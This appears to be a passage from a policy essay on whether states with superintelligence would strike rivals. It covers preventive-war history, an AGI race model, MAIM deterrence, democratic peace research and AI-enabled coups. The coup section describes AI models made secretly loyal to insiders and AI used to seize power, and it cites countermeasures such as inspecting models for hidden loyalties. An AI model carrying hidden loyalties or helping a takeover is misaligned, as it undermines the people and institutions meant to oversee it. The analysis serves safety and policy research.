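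Counting plans as well as attacks gave Fuhrmann and Kreps more cases, but it means their study shows who feels threatened better than it shows who acts. Many of the actual attacks, such as Iraq's raids on Iran's Bushehr reactor in the 1980s, also came during wars already under way. China would fit all three conditions from Washington's perspective, since the two countries fought in Korea, while the United States would fit two from Beijing's. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied only targets without nuclear weapons, so their results can't show how either country would weigh the other's ability to retaliate.

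The best-known peacetime decisions differ widely in how they turned out.

| Target | Threat perceived | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | President Kennedy expected a nuclear-armed China to be a reckless enemy | The United States studied an attack and sounded out Moscow, then held back | China tested its first bomb in October 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel feared that the Osirak reactor would produce plutonium for bombs | Israel bombed the reactor | Iraq lost the reactor and began a secret weapons programme |
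| Syria, 2007 | Israel found a hidden reactor built with North Korean help | The United States declined to attack, so Israel did | Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel said Iran was close to being able to build a bomb | Israel attacked, and the United States joined in nine days later | Iran's enrichment plants suffered heavy damage, but inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium |
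| Iran, February 2026 | The United States and Israel said Iran was rebuilding its programme and expanding its missile force | They attacked together and killed Iran's supreme leader | Iran struck Israel and targets across the Gulf |

The Chinese case is the closest to a contest between great powers. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. The State Department planner Robert Johnson argued that a small Chinese arsenal would hardly change the military balance, and that bombing would delay the programme by only a few years. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked. China did not become the reckless nuclear power that Kennedy had feared, and in 1972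 President Nixon went to Beijing to improve relations.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, finds that the Osirak raid, often cited as proof that such strikes work, had mixed results. She finds that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid. The attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to start one, although it forced his scientists onto a slower technical route. The 1991 Gulf War then ended the programme. The strike on Syria is the clearest success. Syria had one known reactor, relied on foreign help and soon fell into civil war.

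An attacker can destroy a nuclear programme's buildings more easily than it can confirm that the programme has ended. In Iran, the first attack led to a second within nine months. President Trump said the June 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the main sites, but when the second war began, inspectors still couldn't account for about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade.

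None of these targets had a nuclear weapon, and Iraq and Syria each had one main reactor to hit. An American attack on China's AI industry, or a Chinese attack on America's, would have many more targets and would risk nuclear retaliation. Based on this record, strikes seem plausible against a weak state building advanced AI, but much less plausible between the United States and China.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

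Before a state can use superintelligence, it has to decide how fast to pursue it. The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models that decision as a game in which two countries each choose steady or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c from dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

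Accelerating against a steady rival pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the expected gain from a better chance of coming first. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16, and the payoffs to one country are as follows.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Steady | 66 | 56 |
| Steady | Accelerated | 34 | 24 |
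| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 40 |

When c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both get 50 when they could have had 60. When c is 20, neither wants to accelerate if the other is steady. But if one country believes the other is accelerating, it will accelerate too, because it expects to suffer the harm anyway and wants a better chance of being first. A false belief about the rival is therefore enough to start a race that neither country wants.

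Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a pace that they keep until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI in the meantime. In this version, restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems far away. With c at 10 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, both countries can stay steady if doing so earns them at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, staying steady has to earn them at least 6 more per round.

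The model assumes that AGI will certainly arrive and that both countries see the same risks and rewards. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that governments may disagree about the risks and rewards, and that the country in second place might gain by copying the leader. The model also leaves out attacks. If a country could sabotage a rival that accelerated, accelerating would be less attractive, which is the basis of MAIM.

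### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that a government has reason to stop a rival from trying to set off an intelligence explosion. The rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and possibly gain a strategic monopoly. The government probably can stop the project while advanced AI still depends on large data centres. The rival can foresee this, so it has little to gain by starting. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in this position, whether or not they have adopted it as policy.

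To keep it stable, they advise governments to tell one another in advance which projects would provoke which response, so that sabotage isn't mistaken for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and using inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones. They argue that moving computers underground to protect them would take years, and that a rival could act before the work was finished.

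Critics doubt that a rival would recognise when to act. In RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Delaney thinks China would probably notice American progress in time if it took months or years. A very fast advance could catch China unprepared, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. The unexpected discovery of a better algorithm could also invalidate this reasoning.

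Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They propose watching for AI systems that carry out AI research with little human help, because progress could suddenly speed up at that point. They add that deterrence doesn't need a perfectly sharp line. Nuclear powers have lived with vague lines for decades, but they were mostly deterring visible acts such as invasions. Companies already use AI for much of their research work, and the human share could shrink so gradually that outsiders would disagree about whether anyone had crossed the line.

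Sabotage might also achieve too little. Developers can keep copies of a model in several places and resume training from a saved version. The owner of a destroyed data centre loses money and time, but the researchers still know how to build the system. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states have many methods and could move to harsher ones if the mild ones failed. Such attacks may delay a project, but the rival would learn from each one where to improve its defences.

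Escalation is the more serious problem. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near paranoia. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because it requires a state to attack before its rival has harmed anyone. Neither side gained by striking first during the Cold War, because the other could still retaliate. MAIM also gives states a reason to go faster, since a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted might be able to block their attacks.

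MAIM could also give the leading state a motive to strike. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined an armed householder meeting an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. A state with a new superintelligence would know that its rival had threatened to disable the system. It might use the system to disable the rival's hackers and missiles first, and could regard this as self-defence. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that an unrestrained race is more dangerous. They may be right that rivals will consider sabotage whatever theorists recommend, but their case that threatening sabotage would keep the peace is much weaker.

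### Planning for strikes on China's AI

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, a study of what the United States and China might do as AGI approached. Stokes, a former Obama administration official, recommends that American officials run an exercise to explore at what point and how they might try to block a Chinese AGI project. He also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China builds AGI first, and opening diplomatic channels on AI with Beijing.

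Most of the publicity about the study concerned its discussion of what a country that has fallen behind could do. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's suggestion that the "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him calling missiles and bombs the "final option" and the most dangerous one. Both headlines make the study sound more like a call for bombing than its published recommendations do. The study only assumes that AGI exists or is close, and takes no position on whether it will arrive, although Wilkins and TechRadar both report that it treats AGI as inevitable.

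*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, published in the Chinese Communist Party newspaper *Global Times*, calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It emphasises that CNAS's founders include Kurt Campbell, who later served in the White House, and suggests that the study's ideas could become official policy. The reaction illustrates the security dilemma. A careful government might run the exercise Stokes recommended to learn why strikes would be a mistake, but a Chinese official reading *Global Times* would have learned that influential Americans were thinking about bombing China.

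Either side could use Stokes's reasoning. American officials believe their country is ahead, so for now China is the state that would have to consider sabotage. TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres, and reports that Iran has already hit some Amazon Web Services data centres, taking American military capabilities offline. Those attacks came during a war, but they show that military planners already treat data centres as targets.

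### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes "resilient equilibrium" as an alternative to MAIM. The United States and China would publicly promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its data centres, power grid and other vital systems harder to disable. It would keep several ways to retaliate, so that nobody could expect to attack it with impunity. Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, propose "AGI Rideout", a strategy that aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. It too emphasises resilience and borrows from the measures that stabilised the Cold War.

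Mazarr is confident because he expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, so that no single step will give one country control over the other. Current systems do improve unevenly, but hacking is one of their strengths. AI could be mediocre at biology or military strategy and still be good enough at breaking into networks to frighten a rival.

A state could also easily break a promise not to attack, and Mazarr admits that there is too little trust to rely on promises alone. Resilience is more reliable because a state can achieve it without trusting anyone. Some resilience measures could still alarm rivals. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI facilities, but a state building superintelligence in secret would do the same, and doing so would make it harder for rivals to check that the state was keeping any agreement. Backup power, better cybersecurity and emergency planning don't have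 this drawback, so a government that wanted to be safer without frightening its rival would do well to start with them.

### Is China racing?

Much of the American case for developing AI quickly assumes that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that there is little evidence of a Chinese government effort to win such a race, and that believing in one could bring it about. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, the AI race so far looks something like the missile gap, the Soviet lead in missiles that Americans feared in the late 1950s but that did not exist.

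Two articles trace how this belief developed in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how a few officials with a background in AI policy helped design the October 2022 limits on chip exports to China, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Senior Biden administration officials became more concerned about AGI after that. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, says that a general worry about the misuse of AI turned into one about China specifically, and about the unspecified advantages it would gain from reaching AGI first. This history doesn't make the belief false, and even the mistaken American fear of a missile gap was a response to real Soviet missiles.

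Some powerful Chinese organisations, however, do want to build AGI or superintelligence. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025), from a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, one of the three people who proposed MAIM, identifies two research institutes in Beijing that work explicitly towards AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company's goal went beyond AGI to superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder has called AGI his company's aim.

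The evidence about the Chinese state is weaker. An article in American Affairs contrasts the American picture of a sprint to AGI with how senior figures in China discuss AI. Mazarr reports that most studies of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. CNAS calls the Chinese approach a "messy and still-developing mix", in which AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government but doesn't guide the AI community as it does in Silicon Valley.

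The United States and China should also be judged by the same standard. If the stated aims of companies and institutes count, both countries are pursuing AGI, and a few of their companies are pursuing superintelligence. If only a declared national programme counts, SCSP noted in January 2025 that the United States had none either. American leaders talk more openly about a race, however. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which a Chinese planner could reasonably read as a statement of intent.

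The Chinese government is probably not yet in an all-out race to superintelligence, but it is reasonable to think it might join one. American pressure could make that more likely, as could a breakthrough by a Chinese company that caught the leadership's attention. One warning sign would be an order to move large numbers of advanced chips from commercial services to a single closed project. China is short of such chips, so its companies would feel the loss quickly, and foreign analysts would have a fair chance of noticing.

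## Are democracies less likely than autocracies to attack first?

Much of the American argument for reaching superintelligence before China rests on the belief that a democracy would be less dangerous with it. Most research on war defines a democracy as a state whose voters can remove the government in competitive elections and whose legislature and courts can restrain it between elections. An autocracy is a state without such elections. Political scientists have compared how often each kind of state starts wars for decades, and their findings only partly support the belief that democracies are less dangerous.

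### The case for democratic leadership in AI

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner warns that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence for world conquest. A dictator's robot soldiers would obey him perfectly, so he would no longer fear a coup or a popular revolt. Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies to stay well ahead of such governments. He admits he doesn't know what China's leaders intend, and that anyone with superintelligence would feel a "terrible temptation" to impose their own plan on humanity. He hopes the American constitution's division of powers would help the United States resist that temptation.

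Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar case. In 2024 he called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes that phrase as an example of what would alarm China and Russia. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei ranks the holders of powerful AI that worry him most. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies second, ahead of other autocracies and AI companies like his own. He would still arm the democracies, "carefully and within limits", because he sees no other way to counter autocracies.

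Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could gain a 12-to-24-month lead by tightening limits on chip exports and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. But *2028* is mostly about repression inside China and who will set the rules for AI, and it gives no evidence that democracies are less likely to attack. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

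Some of these proposals would themselves be offensive uses of AI. Amodei wants democracies to give their intelligence services AI with which to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which is a form of subversion. He may believe that democracies would attack for good reasons, but that doesn't mean they wouldn't attack. Current Affairs, an American political magazine, calls his picture of good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and complains that the United States had just invaded a sovereign country. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the plan for a democratic coalition would harm American security, whatever one thinks of either side's values.

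### Peace between democracies

Democracies almost never fight one another. Researchers at CDDRL (2026), a Stanford University centre for the study of democracy, trace this idea to the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who proposed in the 18th century that the spread of republics could end Europe's constant wars. Kant reasoned that citizens who would have to fight and pay for a war would be slow to agree to one. The political scientist R. J. Rummel later counted 353 pairs of countries that fought each other in wars between 1816 and 1991, and found no pair in which both were democracies. In 155 pairs a democracy fought a non-democracy, and in the other 198 neither side was a democracy.

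One doubtful case is the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan, which both had elected governments, although Pakistan's army planned the operation. Democracies were rare before the 20th century, so chance alone would have produced few wars between them. Researchers also disagree about what caused the peace between democracies. During the Cold War, most democracies had a common enemy in the Soviet Union, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms regardless of how they were governed. Barnhart, Dafoe and colleagues (2024), in *The Suffragist Peace*, find that the evidence fits the view that the peace came from giving women the vote and not merely from the rise of democracy.

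The peace between democracies would reassure France or Japan if the United States had superintelligence, but not China or Russia. Tomz and Weeks (2013) point out in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* that Kant's reasoning predicts democracies should be peaceful towards everyone, because a war against a dictator also costs lives and money. Historically, though, they have avoided war mainly with each other. Studies disagree about whether democracies start somewhat fewer conflicts overall, and any difference is much less consistent than the peace between democracies.

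The usual statistics may also understate how often democracies attack first. Britain and France conquered large parts of Africa and Asia while they were becoming democracies, and lists of wars between states leave out many of those campaigns because the societies attacked were not counted as states. Those conquests involved a wide gap in technology, so they are closer to the case of superintelligence than most of the wars in Rummel's list. The United States, a democracy, is also the only country to have used atomic bombs in war.

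### Choosing wars they can win

Dan Reiter and Allan Stam's *Democracies at War* (2002) compares how different kinds of government did in wars since 1816. Its figures leave out draws, and "mixed" means governments between democracy and dictatorship.

| Government | Wars it started and won | Wars it started and lost | Success rate as attacker | Success rate when attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 14 | 1 | 93% | 63% |
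| Mixed | 21 | 15 | 58% | 40% |
| Dictatorship | 21 | 14 | 60% | 34% |

Reiter and Stam think democracies win the wars they start largely because they choose them carefully. An elected leader who loses a war will probably lose the next election, while many dictators survive defeat. Open debate also gives a democratic government better information, because newspapers and opposition politicians can criticize a bad plan before anyone carries it out.

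Fifteen wars is a small sample, so the true success rate for democracies could be anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%. Alexander Downes objected in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009) that Reiter and Stam had left out draws and had classed states that joined a war late as targets. When he changed both, democracies no longer had a reliable advantage. Voters can also push a leader into a bad war. Downes's example is President Johnson, who escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965 partly because he feared that losing South Vietnam would hurt him politically at home, although his advisers gave him little reason to expect a quick victory.

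If Reiter and Stam are even roughly right, democratic caution would restrain an attacker least when its advantage was decisive, so their finding offers limited reassurance about superintelligence. Suppose a cautious government attacks only when it has at least a 90% chance of winning, while a rash one attacks at 60%. If ordinary weapons give each a 70% chance, only the rash government goes to war. If superintelligence raises the chance to 95%, the risk of losing no longer deters the cautious government either.

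The same caution would matter much more against a rival that could still retaliate. If a president's disarming strike missed one submarine and it retaliated, the surviving voters would hold the president accountable for the damage.

### Democracies and preventive war

A state with superintelligence would be most tempted to attack when it expected to lose its lead, so it matters whether democracies fight preventive wars. Randall Schweller argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that they don't, at least against rising powers of roughly equal strength. In his account, a declining democracy seeks allies to balance a rising autocracy but reaches an accommodation with a rising democracy. Schweller thought voters would be unwilling to support a war against a danger that hadn't yet appeared, and that many would think it immoral. Truman's and Eisenhower's decisions not to attack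 the Soviet Union fit his argument.

Jack Levy replied in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008) that history contradicts any broader claim that democracies rarely or never fight preventive wars. In September 1955 Egypt announced a large purchase of Soviet-bloc weapons through Czechoslovakia. Israel's leaders expected the military balance to turn against them once Egypt learned to use the weapons, and this was one of their main reasons for attacking in October 1956. Britain and France, both democracies, had secretly agreed to join the attack. Israel's later attacks on nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran were also preventive.

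The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the largest case. President George W. Bush's administration spoke of "pre-emption", but Iraq was not about to attack the United States. Officials argued mainly that it might later acquire nuclear weapons or pass other weapons to terrorists. Congress authorised force in October 2002 by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate, and about seven in ten Americans supported the war when it began. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons. American institutions worked as they should in that legislators debated and voted, but those legislators relied on intelligence that the government had collected and presented to them.

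Scott Silverstone's *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007) offers an explanation for why Truman refrained from preventive war and Bush did not. He argues that in the early Cold War most Americans regarded a war without an imminent threat as plain aggression, and that this norm restrained their leaders. By the 1990s the norm had faded. The Clinton administration considered attacking North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994 with little concern for it, and it was nearly absent from the American debate in 2003. If Silverstone is right, American restraint in 1950 depended on a moral belief, which a democracy can lose even if it continues to hold elections.

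Relative strength also explains much of this record. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in 1950, when Soviet forces could have overrun Western Europe, but it did invade Iraq in 2003, when the Iraqi army had never recovered from the Gulf War. Schweller's rule may hold because wars between near-equals are so dangerous. If so, it would mostly stop applying once a democracy had a decisive lead. A rival such as China could go from near-equal to weak target within a few years, even if the United States remained just as democratic.

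### Bosses, juntas and machines

Treating all autocracies alike hides large differences between them. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks 2012) sorts them by whether other powerful people can hold the leader to account and whether those people are civilians or soldiers. *Checks and Balances* (Williams) describes the four resulting types. A personalist regime is an autocracy in which no group or institution can punish or remove the leader.

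| | Civilian | Military |
|---|---|---|
| One unchecked leader | Boss | Strongman |
| Leader answers to others in the regime | Machine | Junta |

In a machine, senior party officials can remove a leader whose foreign ventures fail, and they tend to be sceptical about using force. A junta's leader answers to military officers, who take a more favourable view of force. Bosses and strongmen answer to nobody, and Weeks argues that they are also unusual people, because someone who fought his way to sole power is likely to think violence works.

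She tested these ideas on military disputes from 1946 to 1999. Machines were no more likely than democracies to start a dispute, while juntas, bosses and strongmen all started them more often than machines. If that is right, whether somebody in the regime can punish the leader matters more than whether ordinary citizens can vote. The disputes she counted include threats and shows of force as well as wars, so the results are a better guide to coercion than to an all-out attack.

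Weeks's *Dictators at War and Peace* examines Saddam Hussein and Stalin as unchecked leaders, as well as Argentina's junta at the time of the Falklands War, Japan's military government, and North Vietnam's communist party. North Vietnam's leaders debated at length how far to escalate the war in the South, then escalated it and won. A party machine can therefore be aggressive when its members agree that a war is worth fighting.

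An earlier paper, *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (Peceny and Butler 2004), similarly reports that single-party regimes tend to be somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies, while personalist dictatorships are more prone to conflict. The evidence that juntas start more conflicts is weaker, because soldiers are more likely to take power in countries whose neighbours threaten their territory, and such countries would have more disputes under any government. When researchers account for those threats, the link between military rule and starting conflicts can disappear.

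### Where China and Russia fit

For most of the period after Mao Zedong's death in 1976, China fits Weeks's description of a machine. Senior party figures shared power, the constitution limited presidents to two terms, and the leadership changed hands without violence in 2002 and 2012. China last fought a large war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam, which was also ruled by a communist party. Under Mao it had fought the United States in Korea, India in 1962 and the Soviet Union on their border in 1969.

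Xi Jinping has weakened the limits on China's leader. In March 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to two to remove the presidential term limit. In a *Journal of Democracy* article that year, Susan Shirk, a former American diplomat, described a return to personalistic rule. Xi took a third term as party leader in 2022 and filled the party's top committee with his allies. In October 2025 the party expelled one of the two vice-chairmen of its military commission and eight other senior officers. Joseph Fewsmith's *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021) argues that the earlier limits were never as firm as foreigners believed, so Xi may differ less from his predecessors than he seems to.

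China under Xi is probably closer to a boss regime than to a machine, though he still rules through a large party with its own procedures. Outsiders can't easily tell whether his colleagues could remove him, and may find out only if those colleagues try. Since 2012 China has threatened Taiwan and confronted its neighbours at sea, but it has not fought a war. Weeks's results are therefore a reason to worry more about China than in 2005, but they are not a forecast that it would attack.

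Russia today is easier to classify. Before invading Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin questioned his security council on television and corrected his intelligence chief, who had stumbled over his answer. Few members of the government seem to have known about the plan to invade. For earlier years, the classification depends on the source. One widely used dataset on autocracies classifies Russia as a personalist autocracy from 1993. The Polity project, which scores countries from −10 to 10, gave Russia a 6 from 2000 to 2006, the minimum score for a democracy by its usual standard.

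Americans have far more ways to punish a leader for a failed war than Chinese or Russians have. Congress can refuse money, courts can block some orders, and voters can replace a president. But most of these checks work slowly. A president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and presidents have often begun smaller attacks without a vote in Congress. Preventing an attack that would be over in a day depends heavily on the president's judgment and on whether officers obey the order.

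### What voters would support

Tomz and Weeks tested whether voters hold back a preventive attack. In 2010 they asked 762 people in Britain and 1,273 in the United States to imagine a country that was about to build its first nuclear weapon. They randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, whether it was an ally and how much it traded with the respondent's country. Respondents then said whether they would support a military strike on the imagined country's nuclear sites.

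| | Support if the target is an autocracy | Support if the target is a democracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 34% | 21% | 13 points |
| United States | 53% | 42% | 11 points |

Because the descriptions were otherwise identical, regime type must have caused the difference. It did so mainly because respondents thought a nuclear-armed democracy would be less threatening and attacking one would be more immoral. Their expectations about the war's losses and chance of success mattered less. This makes the finding more relevant to superintelligence, because the moral objection would remain even if victory were certain and losses were low.

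More than half of the Americans in the survey supported attacking an autocracy that had attacked nobody, and about four in ten supported attacking a democracy. An American president who wanted to disable a Chinese AI project might therefore start with considerable public support, although a strike on a country that already had nuclear weapons would be far more frightening than the one in the survey.

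Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025), in *Separate but Unequal*, offer another explanation for the gap. They argue that Americans who read the word "democracy" picture a mostly white country and are therefore reluctant to attack it. Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, re-examined the data and disagree. When an earlier survey asked people to describe the imaginary country in their own words, nobody mentioned skin colour, and fewer than one in 20 used a word such as "Western" or "Middle Eastern". In Rathbun and colleagues' experiments, respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly non-white country, and they remained less willing to attack a democracy even when the description stated its racial make-up. This evidence suggests that democracy itself affects what Americans will support.

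The effect may not extend to autocracies' citizens. Respondents to a similar survey in China did not clearly distinguish between democracies and other countries once they were told whether the United Nations approved of using force. Opinion polls also matter only if leaders respond to them, which they seem to do to some extent. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports that public backing made British legislators and British and American officials more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike.

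### War without voters or soldiers

All of this evidence comes from wars that the public knew about and that people had to fight. Superintelligence could change both conditions. Democracies have already acted covertly against elected governments when their own voters weren't watching. In 1954 the CIA organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president, and it spent years working against Chile's elected government before the coup of 1973. Neither case counts as a war, so neither appears in the statistics on peace between democracies. If superintelligence made sabotage and subversion much more effective, a democracy could do far more harm to other states, including other democracies, without asking its citizens.

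Secrecy also weakens the process by which democracies are supposed to choose their wars well. The government would have to decide in private whether its AI had found every Chinese submarine. Journalists couldn't challenge that estimate because they wouldn't see it, and advisers would face much the same pressure to agree with the leader as advisers in an autocracy. Leaders would still fear losing an election, because a failed attack on a nuclear power could not stay secret for long.

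Weapons that put few soldiers at risk also weaken the legislature's control over war. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a 1973 law requires a president to end "hostilities" within 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves them. When American bombing in Libya passed that limit in 2011, President Obama's lawyers argued that the operation didn't amount to hostilities, partly because there were no ground troops and American forces were in little danger. That argument would be even stronger for a campaign carried out by hacking and drones.

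Research on public opinion suggests that voters would also object less to a war fought by machines. Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found in *Drafting Support for War* (2011) that Americans were less willing to back a war if it would mean conscription. Jonathan Caverley argues in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that when a democracy replaces soldiers with expensive machines, the average voter bears less of the cost of war and supports a more aggressive policy. His theory predicts that a rich democracy would be more warlike with a robot army than with a conscript army.

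Fewer people would also take part in the decision if it had to be made quickly. Congress took about five weeks to authorise war against Iraq after Bush asked for its support. If the government believed a rival was days from an intelligence explosion, the president might consult a few legislators by telephone, or none.

These changes would affect autocracies too. Anthropic notes that dictators have always depended on human enforcers and that AI could end this dependence. A ruling party restrains its leader only because he needs the cooperation of officials and generals, and he would need them less if AI could do their work. But democracies have more restraints to lose. Superintelligence might make an elected president much freer to attack, but would leave an already unchecked dictator about as free as before. The difference between democracies and autocracies would shrink even if elections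 continued as normal.

### Seizing power at home

Elections might not continue in a democracy that built superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat every foreign army would give whoever controlled it the same advantage over the rest of their own country. An American project that won the race might then destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. Racing would make this more likely because the developers would have to work fast and in secret, leaving Congress and the public little time to decide who should control the system.

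*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways to seize power using AI. A head of state could commission military AI that obeys him personally and ignores the law. An executive or engineer at an AI company could make a model secretly loyal to them, and it would act on that loyalty once the army had installed copies throughout its systems. A small group could keep the best models to itself and use them for hacking, propaganda and planning while everyone else had weaker ones. In each case the plotters would need far fewer human helpers than in the past.

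South Korea shows how much those helpers can matter. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly and avoided using force. Within three hours, 190 legislators had got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Robot soldiers would have hesitated only if someone had designed them to. Prosecutors later charged Yoon with sending drones over Pyongyang that October to provoke North Korea and create an excuse for emergency rule. Yoon denied the charge. If it is true, an elected leader secretly used drones against a nuclear-armed neighbour as a step towards taking power at home.

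One reply to these warnings is that control of AI is too widely spread for such a coup. Several American companies have models of similar ability, and a president would need at least one of them to cooperate and the others not to interfere. This is a real protection for now, but it would weaken if one company pulled far ahead during an intelligence explosion, or if the government merged the leading companies into a single project to beat China. Hadshar and Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues against such a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power, though it accepts that a single project might be easier to protect from spies.

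A leader who seized power this way would turn a democracy into a personalist regime, the kind that Weeks finds more likely to start conflicts than a party machine or a democracy. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011) that leaders are more likely to start a conflict when they fear being removed by force, because a victory may save them. A dictator with perfectly loyal machines would have no such fear, which is one reason to expect less aggression than Weeks's results suggest. But he would also have nobody to tell him that his plan was foolish, and only his rivals abroad could still threaten him.

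Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, inspecting models for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents working for a government should refuse illegal orders, as soldiers are supposed to. These measures would protect citizens from their own government more than they would protect other countries. An order to arrest the legislature is plainly illegal, but an order to disable a rival's data centres might be lawful under the attacker's own constitution, so a law-following AI could still carry it out.

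## What makes leaders and publics hold back, and when does restraint fail?

Voters and legislatures can restrain a leader only if they know what he is planning. In a secret or very fast attack, the main restraint would be the reluctance of the few people who decide. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists reasons why a human organisation might not use a decisive strategic advantage to take over the world, but he doubts that they would restrain a superintelligent AI pursuing its own goals. A state with superintelligence would fall between these two cases, because people would make the decision with help from a superintelligent adviser.

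### Bostrom's list

Most people and governments dislike large gambles. Bostrom notes that a person typically won't stake all her money on an even chance of doubling it, and that a state typically won't risk all its territory for a 10% chance of making it ten times larger. Both gambles break even on average, but extra gains matter less to someone who already has a lot. As a rough illustration, suppose a government's satisfaction grows with the square root of its territory. It would want at least a 71% chance of success before risking everything to double its territory, and at least a 32% chance before doing so for ten times as much. If a superintelligent adviser found a plan with a 95% chance of success, this kind of caution would no longer prevent an attack, even if the leader were no bolder than before.

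Leaders may also follow rules. Some stop seeking more once they have enough, and some refuse certain acts whatever the result. Bostrom adds that people often seem to be acting out a role, as when a president asks what a president ought to do. Better forecasts would do little to weaken such rules, because a leader who thinks it wrong to start a war will think so whatever the chance of winning. The AI adviser could still find a plan that seems to respect the rule, such as disabling a rival's army without killing anyone, or it might persuade the leader to drop the rule. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others which reports that AI systems are already more persuasive than expert humans.

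Uncertainty is probably the restraint that a superintelligent adviser would weaken most. Bostrom observes that revolutions often disappoint the people who started them, even when they succeed. That risk tends to discourage people from irreversible, norm-breaking and unprecedented acts, such as disarming every other country. A superintelligence might predict the consequences much better, and a leader who believed its forecast would have less reason to hesitate.

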